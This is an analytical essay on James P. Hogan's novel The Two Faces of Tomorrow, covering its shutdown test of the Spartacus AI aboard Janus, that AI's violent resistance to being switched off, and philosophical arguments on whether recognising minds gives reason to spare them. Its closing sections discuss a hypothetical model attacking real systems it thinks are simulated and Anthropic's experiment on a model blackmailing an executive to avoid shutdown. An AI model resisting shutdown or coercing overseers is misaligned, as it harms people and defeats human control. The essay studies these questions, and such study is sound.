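# The peaceful ending of James P. Hogan's The Two Faces of Tomorrow and what it assumes

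## The test aboard Janus and how it ends

In James P. Hogan's 1979 science fiction novel *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, scientists in a world managed by computers build a learning machine called Spartacus. They put it in charge of Janus, an inhabited space station, program it to survive, and then attack it to find out whether they can still switch it off. The attacks grow into a war, which ends peacefully because Spartacus comes to see human beings as fellow intelligences. The ending assumes that a machine will find a reason to let other minds live once it discovers them.

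Hogan trained as an engineer at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough and worked in sales for two computer makers, Honeywell and the Digital Equipment Corporation, before he began writing full time in the year this novel came out. He consulted Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, about the novel's AI, according to a reader on Goodreads' *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* page, and the novel acknowledges Minsky's help. SF Encyclopedia's *Minsky, Marvin* entry records that Minsky also advised Stanley Kubrick on the talking computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A reviewer on LibraryThing's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* page thought that Hogan's account of how the world's computers work together recalled Minsky's "society of mind", the idea that intelligence arises from many small processes, none of them intelligent alone. Minsky took an interest in Hogan's later work too. Tangent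 Online's *Classic James P. Hogan Interview* describes Minsky pacing his living room over an idea for *Realtime Interrupt*, which appears with this novel in Hogan's *Cyber Rogues* (2015).

### Why anyone would hold such a test

In the novel, a computer network called TITAN manages much of the world's transport, industry and infrastructure by the middle of the twenty-first century. Some of its machines run an upgrade called HESPER (Heuristic Self-Programming Routine), which lets them learn. These machines look for connections that nobody has made before and use them to solve problems faster.

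The prologue shows how that can go wrong. A survey crew on the Moon asks TITAN to remove a ridge and gives the job top priority. When the system prompts for constraints, the operator enters none. Such work normally takes hours or days, so when TITAN estimates minutes, the crew assume it's a glitch. But HESPER has found a way to bombard the ridge with a mass driver, a launcher that normally throws raw ore off the Moon to a collecting station. The bombardment removes the ridge and nearly kills the five men at the site.

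No part had failed. Sean Randall explains in a Goodreads review that the designers meant HESPER machines to learn within their own tasks and never to use other machines' equipment, so the one in charge of obstructions should have had no access to anything it could bombard them with. The operator had also not specified that an area must not be shelled while people are in it, a constraint any human digger would have applied without being told.

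Raymond Dyer, the novel's hero, leads a group of computer scientists at the City University of New York who are working on how to supply such unspoken constraints. They are trying to teach common sense to Hector, a simulated character in a simulated world. Hector's attempt to fry an egg shows how much work remains, and one LibraryThing reviewer loved the scene for the way it separates intelligence from common sense. Dyer had also worked on the technology behind HESPER, and three years before the accident he was convinced that nothing could go wrong with it.

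When the government calls Dyer to Washington, he can no longer offer that kind of assurance. The authorities could remove HESPER and accept a slower system that would limit growth, or they could move on to a more intelligent one that would have the common sense HESPER lacks but might also develop aims of its own. Dyer wants to continue his research but can't rule out something worse than what happened on the ridge. In a passage that Chris Branch quotes on Goodreads, the fear is that a system with some overriding purpose would soon work out that "its own continued existence was an essential prerequisite" to achieving it. Branch points out that the computer scientist Stuart Russell made the same argument forty years later with the example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it is dead.

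According to a plot summary on Daily Kos, an American political site, Dyer finds a solution when he remembers a space station built for biological research that was too dangerous to do on Earth, where a leak could have spread. A computer could be quarantined the same way. The government takes over a nearly finished orbital town with its own factories and names it Janus, after the two-faced Roman god, because the future could go either way.

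### The rules of the game

A chapter that Baen, the novel's American publisher, has put online explains the purpose of the experiment. The risks of letting TITAN grow become acceptable if nothing Spartacus can do prevents people from deactivating it, but not if it devises an "unpullable plug". Merely destroying the machine would prove nothing, because a computer that had never faced a threat would not know it was vulnerable, and anyone could switch it off.

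The planners therefore have to teach Spartacus that it is vulnerable, which they can do only by switching parts of it off. A machine that is off can't reason about what happened to it, so they must switch it back on and repeat this many times. Dyer's colleague Kim and her group write the programming that makes each interruption a kind of discomfort. Spartacus is meant to grow mildly worried and curious, and to experiment, "like a dog with an itch", until the discomfort stops. The planners think that a system on Earth might develop a survival drive unaided and interpret an ordinary power cut as an attack. By programming the drive in and then provoking it, they hope to learn quickly what might otherwise emerge only after the system had run a planet for years.

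The team also gives Spartacus repair drones. In a long comic scene in the same chapter, an engineer, Fred Hayes, invites his colleagues to stop a small machine that makes clutch parts. Frank Wescott, the team's sceptic, has argued all along that a manual switch on the power line is enough and that nobody needs an army to prove it. He pulls out circuits, throws away cables, unbolts the motor and puts an axe through the data line, but each time drones repair the damage. He finally stops the machine by switching off the supervising computer, but in a network of TITAN's size any of thousands of other processors could have taken over. Dyer guesses that some of his colleagues are wondering why they should give Spartacus drones at all if this makes their job harder. He answers that the drones represent the wide control over resources that any such system will have in future, and that the test is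 meant to show how far the system would go in using that control in ways nobody intended.

In a later chapter, also on Baen's site, the scientist Melvin Krantz briefs the officers of General Mark Linsay, who commands the troops on Janus, on the plan. Krantz hopes to put Spartacus to sleep without killing it. A few master processors, the Super-Primaries, do for the network what the higher brain does for a human body. If people can always shut these down, they keep control without making the station uninhabitable.

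The team plans to begin by cutting the power to one Super-Primary. A naval lieutenant objects that any decent network would shift the work to other processors. Krantz expects more from a machine with a survival instinct. It should recognize that whatever took out one processor could take out the rest, and so try to route power around the break. Dyer expects to lose this round badly because Spartacus monitors every point in the complex and can try combinations a few billion times faster than people can.

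The humans will then attack the wiring itself. Each Super-Primary draws all its current through a single hand-operated substation, and no rerouting helps once they break the line there. Spartacus would have to send drones to build a bypass, which would mean that it had traced its trouble to a particular place in the physical space outside itself. People would tear the bypass out and the drones would build another. Krantz is sure that a few thousand people can pull a system apart faster than drones can put it together, so the humans would win if Spartacus did nothing more. But the officers worry that Spartacus might reason that whatever does the damage needs access to the place, just as its own drones do to repair it, and close the place off. The humans would then use specialised destroyer drones, or other weapons, to force their way in.

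If this also failed, they would use manual switches to cut off the solar plant that powers Spartacus and everything it controls. A separate fusion plant, with conventional computers outside Spartacus's network, would maintain the air supply and emergency services. Krantz thinks this guarantees victory whatever happens earlier, because "it's only the last round that counts."

Linsay then states the rule for who wins. Every measure up to and including the power switches imitates something engineers could realistically build into TITAN. If the humans can hold Spartacus at any of those points, they could hold a similar system at the same point on Earth. If Spartacus forces them beyond those measures, they must accept that adequate safeguards on a global scale are impracticable and must not risk anything like it with TITAN. In that case they have lost the test, even if they later beat Spartacus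 by means they would not have on Earth.

The plan does provide such means, because there will still be people aboard. In an "Emergency Orange", the garrison stops following the rules of the test, and space agency ships stationed off Janus fire missiles at the dishes that collect its solar power. The ships will also attack automatically if they lose contact with the station for any reason. "Emergency Red" means evacuation, by sealed lifts to the docking port or, if Spartacus holds the hub, through the station's outer rim after the crew have blown the shield away. Krantz regards nearly all of this as padding, and calls the chance that Spartacus will even form a concept of Man as an adversary "remote to say the least".

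The officers aren't told about the last measure. In an Oval Office scene, from another of the chapters on Baen's site, five men learn that Air Force specialists have hidden a fifty-megaton thermonuclear bomb, called Omega, deep in the structure of Janus. A command from Earth can set it off once three coded keys have unlocked it. President Vaughan Nash, a cabinet secretary and the head of the space agency each hold one key, and all three must agree that every other method has failed. Of the people who will live on the station, only Krantz and Linsay are to know. Nash admits that the arrangement is sick but defends it by saying that a few lives may have to be risked to protect many, and that these people chose to go. They volunteered for a dangerous experiment, but without knowing about the bomb. Krantz is certain that nobody will ever use it. Linsay has waited all his life for a worthy opponent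 and would rather die fighting than come home beaten.

### The war and its end

This account of the fighting and the last chapters relies on readers' reviews and the summary at Daily Kos. Life under Spartacus starts out very pleasant, which makes a good case for building more machines like it. Then the humans begin to interfere. Spartacus doesn't understand what is happening, but slowly becomes aware that something outside itself is acting on it. It tries to carry out its functions, the humans block it, and both sides escalate.

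One reader on Goodreads describes a machine that at first only defends itself and then responds with increasing violence, on a station of about 10,000 people. Another says it decides that humans are its biggest problem. According to the 1991 reader on LibraryThing, who gives the fullest account of the plot, Spartacus acts from curiosity, instinct and programmed features that have turned into obsessions, not from anger. The result only looks like aggression, though this makes no practical difference to the people in its way. Casualties mount, and Linsay makes matters worse at one point by ignoring Dyer's correct advice on how to defend against an attack. The same reader found the planners far too conservative in their expectations of Spartacus and wondered whether they had ever read any science fiction.

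The fallbacks fail. The reviews don't describe each failure, but the Oval Office scene implies that they all failed, since the three key-holders could use Omega only after everything else had proved ineffective. By the end, Omega is about to go off.

Linsay leads a last assault, which, according to a reader on LibraryThing, saves lives but doesn't decide the battle and fails in its ultimate objective. The war ends because Spartacus comes to view humans as fellow intelligences, through reasoning explained in the next section. The same reader says that this change postpones the nuclear detonation, and that Hogan prepares for the change with an earlier episode in which Hector protects his simulated dog. Johnny, a reader on Goodreads, puts more weight on fear. In his account, the machine acquires that human trait, and something like an evolved version of a Cold War settlement follows. This is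 a less generous peace than one between fellow minds, though both readers may well be describing the same scene. The novel then promises an even brighter future than the peace and plenty that TITAN had already brought.

The reviews of the novel describe a change in how Spartacus sees people but mention no conversation between the two sides. Another reviewer on LibraryThing finds the ending a little hard to believe because it depends on a career soldier "accepting some scientific theories over hard-bitten common sense." The review doesn't name him, but Linsay is the obvious candidate, since he commands the troops aboard and is one of the two people there who knew about the bomb. The key-holders on Earth would presumably have needed persuading too. Peace therefore requires Spartacus to stop, and then requires a soldier whose troops it has been killing to believe that it stopped for the reason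 the scientists give.

### The manga

Readers who know the story from the manga adaptation by the Japanese artist Yukinobu Hoshino may remember a conversation. Dark Horse published the manga in English in thirteen issues in 1997 and 1998, and later collected it in a single 576-page volume, *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*. One reader on the manga's Goodreads page writes that, after a battle that kills many of the inhabitants, the scientists "manage a dialogue" just before the forced destruction of the station, and that the ending gives hope of a society in which people and machines work together.

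The publisher's summaries give more of the sequence. By the fifth issue, Spartacus has recovered from every attempt to disable it, and its drones have tapped directly into the fusion reactor that powers the station, according to Key Collector Comics' *Released December 1997* listing. If the novel takes the same turn, Krantz's guarantee no longer holds, because his plan for the last round relied on Spartacus being unable to use the fusion plant. Firing missiles at the solar dishes would no longer cut off its power. By the ninth issue, Dyer's team is fighting to survive, according to Dark Horse's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow #9 (of 13)*. Linsay's attack in the tenth is mainly a diversion to keep Spartacus busy while the scientists try to stop Janus from splitting in two, according to Key Collector Comics' *The Two Faces of Tomorrow #10* page.

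Then Spartacus cuts communications and puts a barrier around its systems. In Dark Horse's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow #11 (of 13)*, Spartacus and Dyer each wonder about the other's nature and motives. In issue #12, Dyer has twenty-eight minutes before the bomb goes off to make Spartacus understand that they must cooperate.

It would be risky to assume that any of this also happens in the novel. According to the biographical note on Goodreads, Hoshino bases his work on Western science fiction while "creating a completely different storyline". A reader there suspects that this adaptation is too faithful, but admits they haven't read the original. The reviews of the book don't mention the countdown or the dialogue, and both affect how one judges the ending. The humans have done something to earn the peace if Dyer persuades Spartacus, but not if Spartacus reaches the same conclusion alone.

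### What readers made of the ending

About two thirds of the nearly 900 Goodreads ratings give the novel four or five stars, although nearly all reviewers complain about flat characters and long lectures. The ending gets some of the warmest praise. Johnny found the resolution "human and satisfying", and David King, another Goodreads reviewer, was glad that it differed from other man-against-machine stories he knew. The LibraryThing reviewer who doubted the soldier's change of heart still called the ending satisfying, logical and unexpected. According to the Daily Kos summary, the happy ending makes sense within the story but comes against "nearly impossible odds".

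Others enjoyed the ending without believing it. A Goodreads reviewer in 2017 called it "a bit of fairy tale happiness" but excused it because an author who has to pick one outcome may as well pick a good one. Randall thinks the ending skirts the problem without offering much of a solution, and he calls it a "Deus ex computer program". SFBook's review, *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1999), complains that the fight takes over so quickly that Hogan never answers his original question of whether an artificial intelligence would threaten mankind. This objection is more serious than the one about fairy tales, because a reader can accept every event in the last chapters and still not know what the next Spartacus would do.

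A Goodreads reader called Stacey makes the most practical complaint. She writes that the book's scientists are busy teaching a computer how to get along in the human world, but none of them thinks to teach Spartacus what a human is. If they had told it in advance about another intelligent species, she argues, a lot of people would still be alive. The makers of a system on Earth could simply tell it about humans, so the test on Janus was harsher than the situation it was supposed to imitate, even if the planners wanted to see what Spartacus would work out unaided.

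## How Spartacus concludes that humans think

Recognition means concluding that another being perceives, thinks and has aims. People do this so early in life that they seldom notice they are making an inference. Spartacus has to reach this conclusion from power cuts. The requests it handles for the inhabitants of Janus don't necessarily help, because a machine can handle people's requests without any idea that people exist. HESPER, for example, took an order from a crew and then nearly killed them carrying it out.

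### From faults to shapes

Fred Hayes's workbench demonstration shows how much a machine can do without that idea. In one round of the scene on Baen's site, Wescott tries to hide a fault. He pulls a circuit cartridge out of the machine that makes clutch parts, unplugs the cable to the supervising computer, and then pulls a second cartridge, whose loss the supervisor can't detect. A drone replaces the first cartridge, but nothing happens. Another drone plugs into a test socket, a third inspects the equipment from all angles and finds the cable hanging an inch from its socket, and soon the machine is running again. The supervisor infers from the failed repair that there is another fault and locates it, but it never looks for whoever is causing the faults. When Hayes steps in front of a returning drone, it pauses for a split second and curves round him.

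Spartacus has to go further than that. It probably reasons as follows, though the novel and its reviews support only some of the steps.

1. The same kinds of fault keep coming back. The planned attacks guarantee this, and the programming makes Spartacus want it to stop.
2. The faults have causes at particular places outside the network. In the briefing on Baen's site, Krantz says that building a bypass round a dead substation would prove that Spartacus had grasped this. He calls it a "gigantic leap forward".
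3. Whatever causes the faults has to get to those places, as the drones do to mend them. Krantz raises this as a further possibility.
4. Moving shapes reach those places just before the faults occur. This is a reconstruction, apart from the word "shapes", which comes from a line of the manga that a reviewer quotes on Goodreads.
5. The shapes are trying to achieve something. This is also a reconstruction.
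6. Spartacus tries to achieve things too, and it thinks, so perhaps the shapes think. The line from the manga asks whether they do, "like Spartacus". For the novel, a LibraryThing reader confirms the outcome, that Spartacus comes to view humans as fellow intelligences, but doesn't give the reasoning.

Krantz makes his forecast before anyone has switched Spartacus on. The war suggests that he was right about the early steps but far too cautious about where they would lead.

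The fifth step is the weak point. The shapes might look purposeful because, under Krantz's plan, their methods keep changing while the target stays the same. William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), took this as the mark of a mind. In his example, iron filings drawn towards a magnet will press for ever against a card in the way, but Romeo finds a way round the wall to Juliet. Hayes's drone also found a way round Hayes, however, so Spartacus would need stronger evidence, such as people inventing an answer to a defence that Spartacus had only just invented.

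SFBook's reviewer was annoyed by how amazed the humans are whenever Spartacus makes a simple deduction. Peter Jones, on the novel's Goodreads page, complains that Spartacus doesn't start thinking until 70% of the way through and then does so spontaneously, for no good reason. They may both be right, about different steps. Working out that a saboteur needs access should be easy for a system that can track down a hidden cable. Concluding from this that the saboteur has a mind is much harder, and readers can reasonably want to see how Spartacus does it.

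### Arguing from one's own case

"Like Spartacus" is an argument from analogy, a traditional answer to how anyone knows that other people have minds. John Stuart Mill gave the classic version in *An Examination of Sir William Hamilton's Philosophy* (1865). A person knows from their own case that feelings follow what happens to their body and lead to outward behaviour. In other people, they can observe only the bodily events and the behaviour. Since those people have similar bodies and behave in similar ways, the person concludes that they have feelings too, linking the two.

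Bertrand Russell, in *Human Knowledge* (1948), treated this as an inference from effects to causes. Suppose someone knows from experience that a certain kind of thought causes a certain kind of behaviour. When they see that behaviour but can't observe whether such a thought caused it, they may infer that one did, provided that the behaviour rarely has any other cause.

The standard objection is that this generalises from one case. Someone who has opened one box and found a coin has little reason to believe that every box contains a coin. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) how he could generalise the one case "so irresponsibly". A defender can answer that the one case contains thousands of episodes in which a thought led to an action, but they all come from the same mind.

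Spartacus is in a worse position than Mill's thinker, who has the same kind of body as the people he wonders about. As the LibraryThing reader observes, Spartacus has a different sense of being. It isn't in any one place, and its senses are spread across the station and unlike human ones. Russell's proviso is also a problem, because Spartacus knows of plenty of purposeful behaviour with no separate mind behind it, such as its own drones finding faults, fetching parts and avoiding obstacles.

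Those drones resemble people more than anything else Spartacus has encountered. They are compact, move about, and go to a particular spot to do something to it. If Spartacus reasons strictly by analogy, it should conclude that the shapes are drones directed by a second Spartacus somewhere out of sight. The humans also send their own drones into the fight, which would strengthen that impression. Spartacus would then attribute a single mind to a distant controller instead of a mind to each human, and would think of killing a soldier as breaking a tool.

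### Predicting the shapes

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett gives an account of belief and desire that doesn't depend on likeness. People can predict what a thing will do from its physics, or from what its designer built it to do. They can also treat it as a rational agent, which Dennett calls taking the intentional stance. They work out what it ought to believe, given what it can perceive, and what it ought to want, given its situation, and then predict that it will do whatever serves those wants best. Chess players treat a chess program this way. They can't follow its calculations, but they can assume that it wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen. Dennett thinks that having beliefs and desires is just being reliably predictable in this way over a wide range of behaviour.

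This suits Spartacus much better. Suppose it seals the corridor that leads to a substation. A recurring fault should then either stop or come back in the same form, while agents who want the substation off should try another corridor or bring something that cuts through doors. Krantz plans to force access with whatever weapons seem appropriate, so the second prediction would come true, and Spartacus would have a reason to keep treating the shapes as agents. It wouldn't matter that they have the wrong sort of body or that Spartacus has only ever known one mind.

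Spartacus could also correct the mistake about the drones through prediction, though not at once. As long as the garrison follows orders, Spartacus might predict its behavior quite well by treating it as a single agent with thousands of moving parts. Giving each shape its own beliefs and aims would improve those predictions only after Spartacus had seen people disobey their commanders or act when cut off from them.

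The intentional stance supports a weaker conclusion than the analogy does. Dennett applied it even to a thermostat, as a very simple case. Spartacus could use it to conclude that humans perceive, reason and want things, which is enough for recognition, but still have no grounds for supposing that anything hurts them. The analogy, if it worked, would let Spartacus suppose that people have something like the discomfort it has when they cut its power. Neither belief would necessarily give it a reason to stop.

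### Where Spartacus could have stopped

Hogan is optimistic that a clever enough machine will keep going until it arrives at the truth about people. But Krantz describes a stable point where it could stop sooner. He tells the officers that "we have no worries" if Spartacus only waits for each fault to reappear and then fixes it again. Spartacus could then explain everything it encounters as a recurring fault, which works well enough for the supervisor on Hayes's bench.

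Spartacus could also stop at a much more dangerous point. The LibraryThing reader takes from the novel that a computer can be a menace without being aware of humans. It only has to find by experiment that some action helps it satisfy an obsession, and that action may happen to harm people. Spartacus controls much of the life support on Janus, so it could learn that faults become rarer in a section after the air goes bad there, without learning why.

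A survival instinct rewards a system for reducing interruptions, and rewards it for explaining them correctly only if the explanation helps. In a long fight against opponents who keep changing their methods, a correct explanation probably would help, so Hogan's optimism has some basis. But recognition then depends on people holding out long enough for understanding them to be useful. If Spartacus had won on the first day, it would have had no use for the idea that the shapes think.

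### Why nobody told it

All this makes it harder to dismiss Stacey's complaint on Goodreads that nobody thought to teach Spartacus what a human is. Dyer's team was already teaching a program about everyday life: FISE, the learning program behind Hector and his egg. When Dyer first proposes the experiment, in a chapter on Baen's site, he says that FISE won't do as it stands because it has adapted to Hector's world, which is too simple. He wants to use the same techniques to build something far more capable than TITAN. Under that plan, Janus would get FISE's learning methods but not whatever FISE has learned about people and their kitchens.

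The same conversation contains the best reply to Stacey. Dyer's superior, Hoestler, points out that they have already assumed TITAN could have a survival drive and need to know what it could do with one. So Dyer proposes a test in which "all the worst-case 'maybes' have already come true". A machine given a helpful introduction to humanity would have been an easier opponent, and they would have learned less about TITAN by beating it.

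That justifies the survival instinct better than it justifies telling the system nothing about humans, because ignorance of humans isn't obviously the worst case. Dyer warns, in the chapter with the drones on Baen's site, that the system could turn its control of the station's services against people if it came to see them as enemies and learned their vulnerabilities. He reassures his colleagues that Janus will be full of safeguards that the system doesn't know about. A machine that understood people from the start would expect hidden safeguards and might look for them. The experiment doesn't show whether such a machine would be friendlier than Spartacus or much more dangerous.

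The planners could still say that it was realistic to leave the machine ignorant of people. HESPER's record on the Moon had shown that a system could serve people for years without allowing for the possibility that they might be in the way, and TITAN might well develop with the same ignorance. Krantz says in another chapter on Baen's site that the object is "to obtain information, not to get people killed", and testing whether a machine would discover people unaided does provide information. But if the team wanted to know how a safer TITAN might behave, it needed a second trial with a machine that had been told about people. Stacey is right that they should have thought of this, though she may be too confident about how many lives it would have saved.

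### Machines that start with the concept

Today's language models start with roughly the understanding of people that Spartacus eventually reaches. Their makers have done what Stacey asked for, on an enormous scale, by training them to predict text, most of it written by people and much of it about what people want, believe and hide from one another. Before anyone gives such a model a task, it can already explain what a person is and make a fair guess at what one will do next.

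This doesn't guarantee that a model will notice people when it matters. Nobody told Spartacus that it was taking part in an experiment, according to a description on LibraryThing. A language model could make the reverse mistake. Suppose its testers tell it that it is in a simulation but have accidentally connected it to the internet. It might break into a real company's computers, believing that neither the company nor its customers exist.

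A model might carry on despite signs that its surroundings were real, if it took them for details of a convincing simulation. Unlike Spartacus at first, it would have the concept of a person, but it would have misjudged whether its actions could affect real people.

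## Whether recognising a mind is a reason to spare it

Regard means giving weight to another being's interests for their own sake. A farmer who keeps a cow healthy for her milk has regard for her only if he would still care about her health once she stopped giving milk. By the end of the novel, Spartacus has recognised that humans think, and the war is over. Unless this is a coincidence, recognising that humans think must give Spartacus a reason to stop fighting.

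The simplest argument the ending could rest on goes like this:

1. Spartacus values its own survival.
2. Humans are minds like Spartacus.
3. So Spartacus has a reason to value the survival of humans.

The first step holds because the planners made it true, and Spartacus works out the second during the war. But the conclusion doesn't follow from these steps. A tennis player can know that her opponent wants to win as much as she does without taking this as a reason to lose.

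The argument also needs the premise that whatever makes Spartacus value its own survival applies equally to other minds. If Spartacus wants minds to continue, and wants to survive because it is one, then discovering thousands of minds aboard Janus gives it thousands more things to protect. But Kim's programming seems to make Spartacus want only its own survival, because it makes Spartacus uncomfortable when someone interrupts its circuits. With only that desire, Spartacus gains no reason to protect the other minds it discovers. A soldier's death doesn't interrupt its circuits, and may prevent an interruption if the soldier was carrying an axe to cut them.

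Recognising humans as minds could make Spartacus more dangerous to them. SFBook's reviewer thought that a survival instinct could easily lead a machine to want to remove possible threats, "like humans and their busy fingers". While Spartacus takes a cut cable for a fault, it only has a reason to repair the cable, but once it knows that someone cut the cable and plans to cut another, it has a reason to attack that person.

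### Hector and the dog

The novel prepares for the missing premise when Hector, the simulated character in Dyer's laboratory, protects his simulated dog. The LibraryThing reader who takes this as foreshadowing doesn't say why Hector does it. He might protect the dog because it belongs to him, as he would any other possession, or because a programmer told him that dogs mustn't come to harm. The scene supports the ending only if Hector worked out for himself that the dog has something to lose and cared about that.

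Even then, Hector's concern for the dog would have to carry over to Spartacus on Janus. If Hector came to care about the dog by living with it, Spartacus wouldn't inherit that concern, because Dyer planned to reuse only the learning methods behind Hector. If such programs naturally extend their own instincts to other creatures, Spartacus might do the same, as Hogan presumably wants readers to suppose. But the dog is an easier case than the humans on Janus, who had tried to switch Spartacus off.

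Spartacus's attacks looked like anger but came from other drives, and people could misread its kindness in the same way. Spartacus might hold its fire because minds are the most interesting thing it has found, which would save lives even if it didn't care about the people it spared. But curiosity about something doesn't guarantee its safety, since Victorian naturalists were intensely curious about butterflies and still pinned them to boards.

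### Nagel's case for the missing premise

The philosopher Thomas Nagel tried to derive the premise from reason alone. *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) starts with prudence. Most people accept that they have a reason now to prevent a toothache next year, even if the thought of it doesn't bother them today. Someone who saw no reason to go to the dentist because the pain was in the future would be acting as if only the present were real. Nagel thinks someone who sees no reason to help others makes a similar mistake by acting as if they were the only real person.

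Nagel's argument would apply to Spartacus roughly as follows. Spartacus judges that there is a reason to stop people cutting its power. It can also describe the station impersonally, as a place containing thousands of minds, without saying which one is its own. If there is still a reason under that description to keep the mind in the computer network alive, the reason can't depend on that mind being "me", and there should be similar reasons to keep the others alive. If the reason disappears, Spartacus makes a judgement about itself in the first person that it can't make when it views itself as one mind among many. Nagel thinks that an agent who accepts this split doesn't fully believe that it is one among many.

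In her summary of Nagel's argument, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard puts at its centre the idea of oneself as "one person among others who are equally real". That is very close to what Spartacus discovers. If Nagel is right, nobody needed to program Spartacus to be kind, because a rational machine that discovered other minds would already have a reason to spare them.

Nagel also appeals to a question parents ask children: "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" The child realises that they would resent it as well as dislike it, and resenting it means thinking that the other person had a reason to stop. They then have to admit that they have the same reason when someone else is getting hurt.

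Spartacus probably wouldn't have to admit this. The designers gave it a discomfort like a dog's itch, and a dog that scratches doesn't think the flea is behaving badly. If Spartacus only wants the interruptions to end, without thinking that anyone else ought to end them, it can ignore the interests of others without being inconsistent. It might start to resent the interruptions after learning that someone is causing them on purpose, but neither the survival instinct nor the discovery guarantees this new attitude.

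Nagel later accepted that some reasons belong to one person. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), his example is that wanting to climb Kilimanjaro gives the climber a reason to go but gives nobody else much reason to help. He still thought severe pain gives everyone a reason to want it to end. A programmed drive to keep running might be more like the wish to climb a mountain, in which case the reason it gives wouldn't extend to others. Human pain would still count, but Spartacus might not know that anything hurts people.

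### Hume and the con artist

David Hume would have rejected the argument at an earlier step. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he held that reason discovers what is true and how to get what one wants, but can't by itself produce a want. He wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". If he is right, learning that a corridor contains twenty thinking soldiers will change what Spartacus does only if it bears on something Spartacus already wants. Spartacus will keep the air on if it wants thinking beings to live, but may not if it wants the corridor quiet.

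Hume believed that people have a natural feeling for others. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he asked whether anyone out walking would tread on a stranger's gouty toes as willingly as on the pavement. He thought not, because of this feeling. His explanation also suggests why the novel's ending feels so reasonable. Readers who discovered that the obstacles in front of them were people would be horrified at what they had done, so they expect Spartacus to react the same way.

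A con artist is a good test of both philosophers' views. Suppose he befriends a widow to take her savings. He knows how lonely she is, which questions she would be too embarrassed to ask her son, and roughly what her life will be like when the money is gone. He clearly recognises her mind, since his living depends on reading it correctly.

Hume can easily explain the con artist, who wants the widow's money and doesn't care about her. Nagel would reply that the con artist has a reason to stop and ignores it, and that he would be outraged if someone did the same to him. Nagel may well be right, but this reason doesn't stop the man from taking her savings. Someone defending Nagel could add that greed makes the man irrational and that a machine needn't share this weakness. But he doesn't behave like someone who has made a mistake. He would correct an error in arithmetic as soon as somebody pointed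 it out, but he could follow Nagel's whole argument and still keep cheating people.

So Nagel may have shown what Spartacus ought to do without giving much reason to expect that it would. The safety of the people aboard Janus depends on what Spartacus actually does.

### Why cleverness isn't enough

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related argument about machines in general in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. He saw nothing paradoxical in a superintelligent machine whose only goal was to count the grains of sand on a particular beach. If people got in the way of the counting, such a machine would study them carefully, and what it learned would make it better at getting round them.

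Bostrom pointed out that his thesis doesn't need Hume to be right. Even if a fully rational agent would care about others, as Nagel thought, a machine could be superb at planning and lack whatever else full rationality requires. This is a problem for a defender of the ending, because nearly everything Spartacus does in the war demonstrates planning. The thesis only says what is possible, though. It implies that Spartacus's intelligence is no evidence that it would care, but it doesn't show that a machine like Spartacus would probably be indifferent.

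Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, tried to explain why people expect a clever machine to care anyway. His *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) discusses old magazine covers on which a monster from space carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist probably never reasoned that a creature that evolved separately would desire human women. Her attractiveness seemed to be a fact about her that any visitor would notice. This is anthropomorphism, which means ascribing human motives or feelings to something without evidence that it has them. Readers of Hogan may make the same mistake if they think humans are plainly worth sparing and Spartacus only has to look closely enough to see it.

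In a later essay, *Sympathetic Minds* (2009), Yudkowsky described sympathy as having evolved in a social species. People predict one another partly by using their own brains as a model, so they tend to feel a little of what they imagine the other person feels. A machine could predict people by other methods and feel nothing. Spartacus has no relatives or evolutionary past, and according to Daily Kos it doesn't think like a human.

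Yudkowsky's account does allow one way for the peaceful ending to happen. If Spartacus understands people by asking what it would do in their place, its own aversion to being switched off might become active when it imagines someone dying. The manga's line about whether the shapes think "like Spartacus" would fit this. But Spartacus is too unlike a soldier to predict one well this way, and if it wanted accurate predictions, it might soon find a better method that didn't involve imagining itself in danger.

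Some people doubt that a powerful machine would lack decency. In a 2016 exchange on Econlib, an economics site, Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan why he wasn't worried about a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. One answer he offered Caplan was that such a machine wouldn't be "un-nice enough to be dangerous", even if it was smarter than people. Hogan's ending works only if something like this is true of a machine that wants only to survive.

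In *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* (2013), Rob Bensinger accepts that any machine clever enough to be dangerous would know what people want, but argues that this knowledge would not change its goals. The machine's makers would have set those goals much earlier, when it was too simple to understand people. If the goals included no concern for people, nothing the machine learned later would make it want to acquire any.

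Events on Janus follow the order that worried Bensinger. The designers put in the survival instinct before they switched Spartacus on, and Spartacus learned about people last. Hogan had seen part of the difficulty himself. In *未来の二つの顔*, a review for Japanese computer scientists under the novel's Japanese title, Tani (2015) recalls Dyer's remark that one sure way to rid a cat of fleas is to throw it into an incinerator. The joke is about a machine that doesn't know the unspoken constraints, but it applies equally to one that knows the fire will kill the cat and wants only to get rid of the fleas.

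### Learning concern from human writing

A language model first learns about people from human writing, and its developers shape its conduct afterwards. They therefore don't have to define harm in code, or hope that a simple machine will keep the right goals as it becomes more intelligent. This answers a good part of Bensinger's worry.

Some people go further and argue that such a model may acquire human concern along with human concepts. Much of what people write, such as letters of condolence or advice to a friend, expresses care for someone. A model that learns to continue a letter of condolence has to learn what a kind person would say next, and it may come to respond that way in its own conduct. An indifferent mind would still be possible, as Bostrom says, but developers who start from human writing might be much less likely to produce one.

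But a model trained to predict text has to predict cruel and manipulative people as well as kind ones, so concern is only one of many patterns of conduct it learns. Human writing also includes many stories about murderous computers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), the AI company Anthropic traced blackmail by its model Claude to such fiction. Hogan's novel would provide examples of both hostility and concern, since Spartacus spends most of the war attacking people and then makes peace with them.

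### Models that knew whom they were harming

Anthropic discovered the habit in experiments published in 2025 on what it called agentic misalignment. In the best-known scenario, a model controls the email at a fictional company called Summit Bridge. It learns from the messages that an executive, Kyle Johnson, intends to shut it down and that he is having an affair. The researchers tested whether it would use the affair to avoid being shut down.

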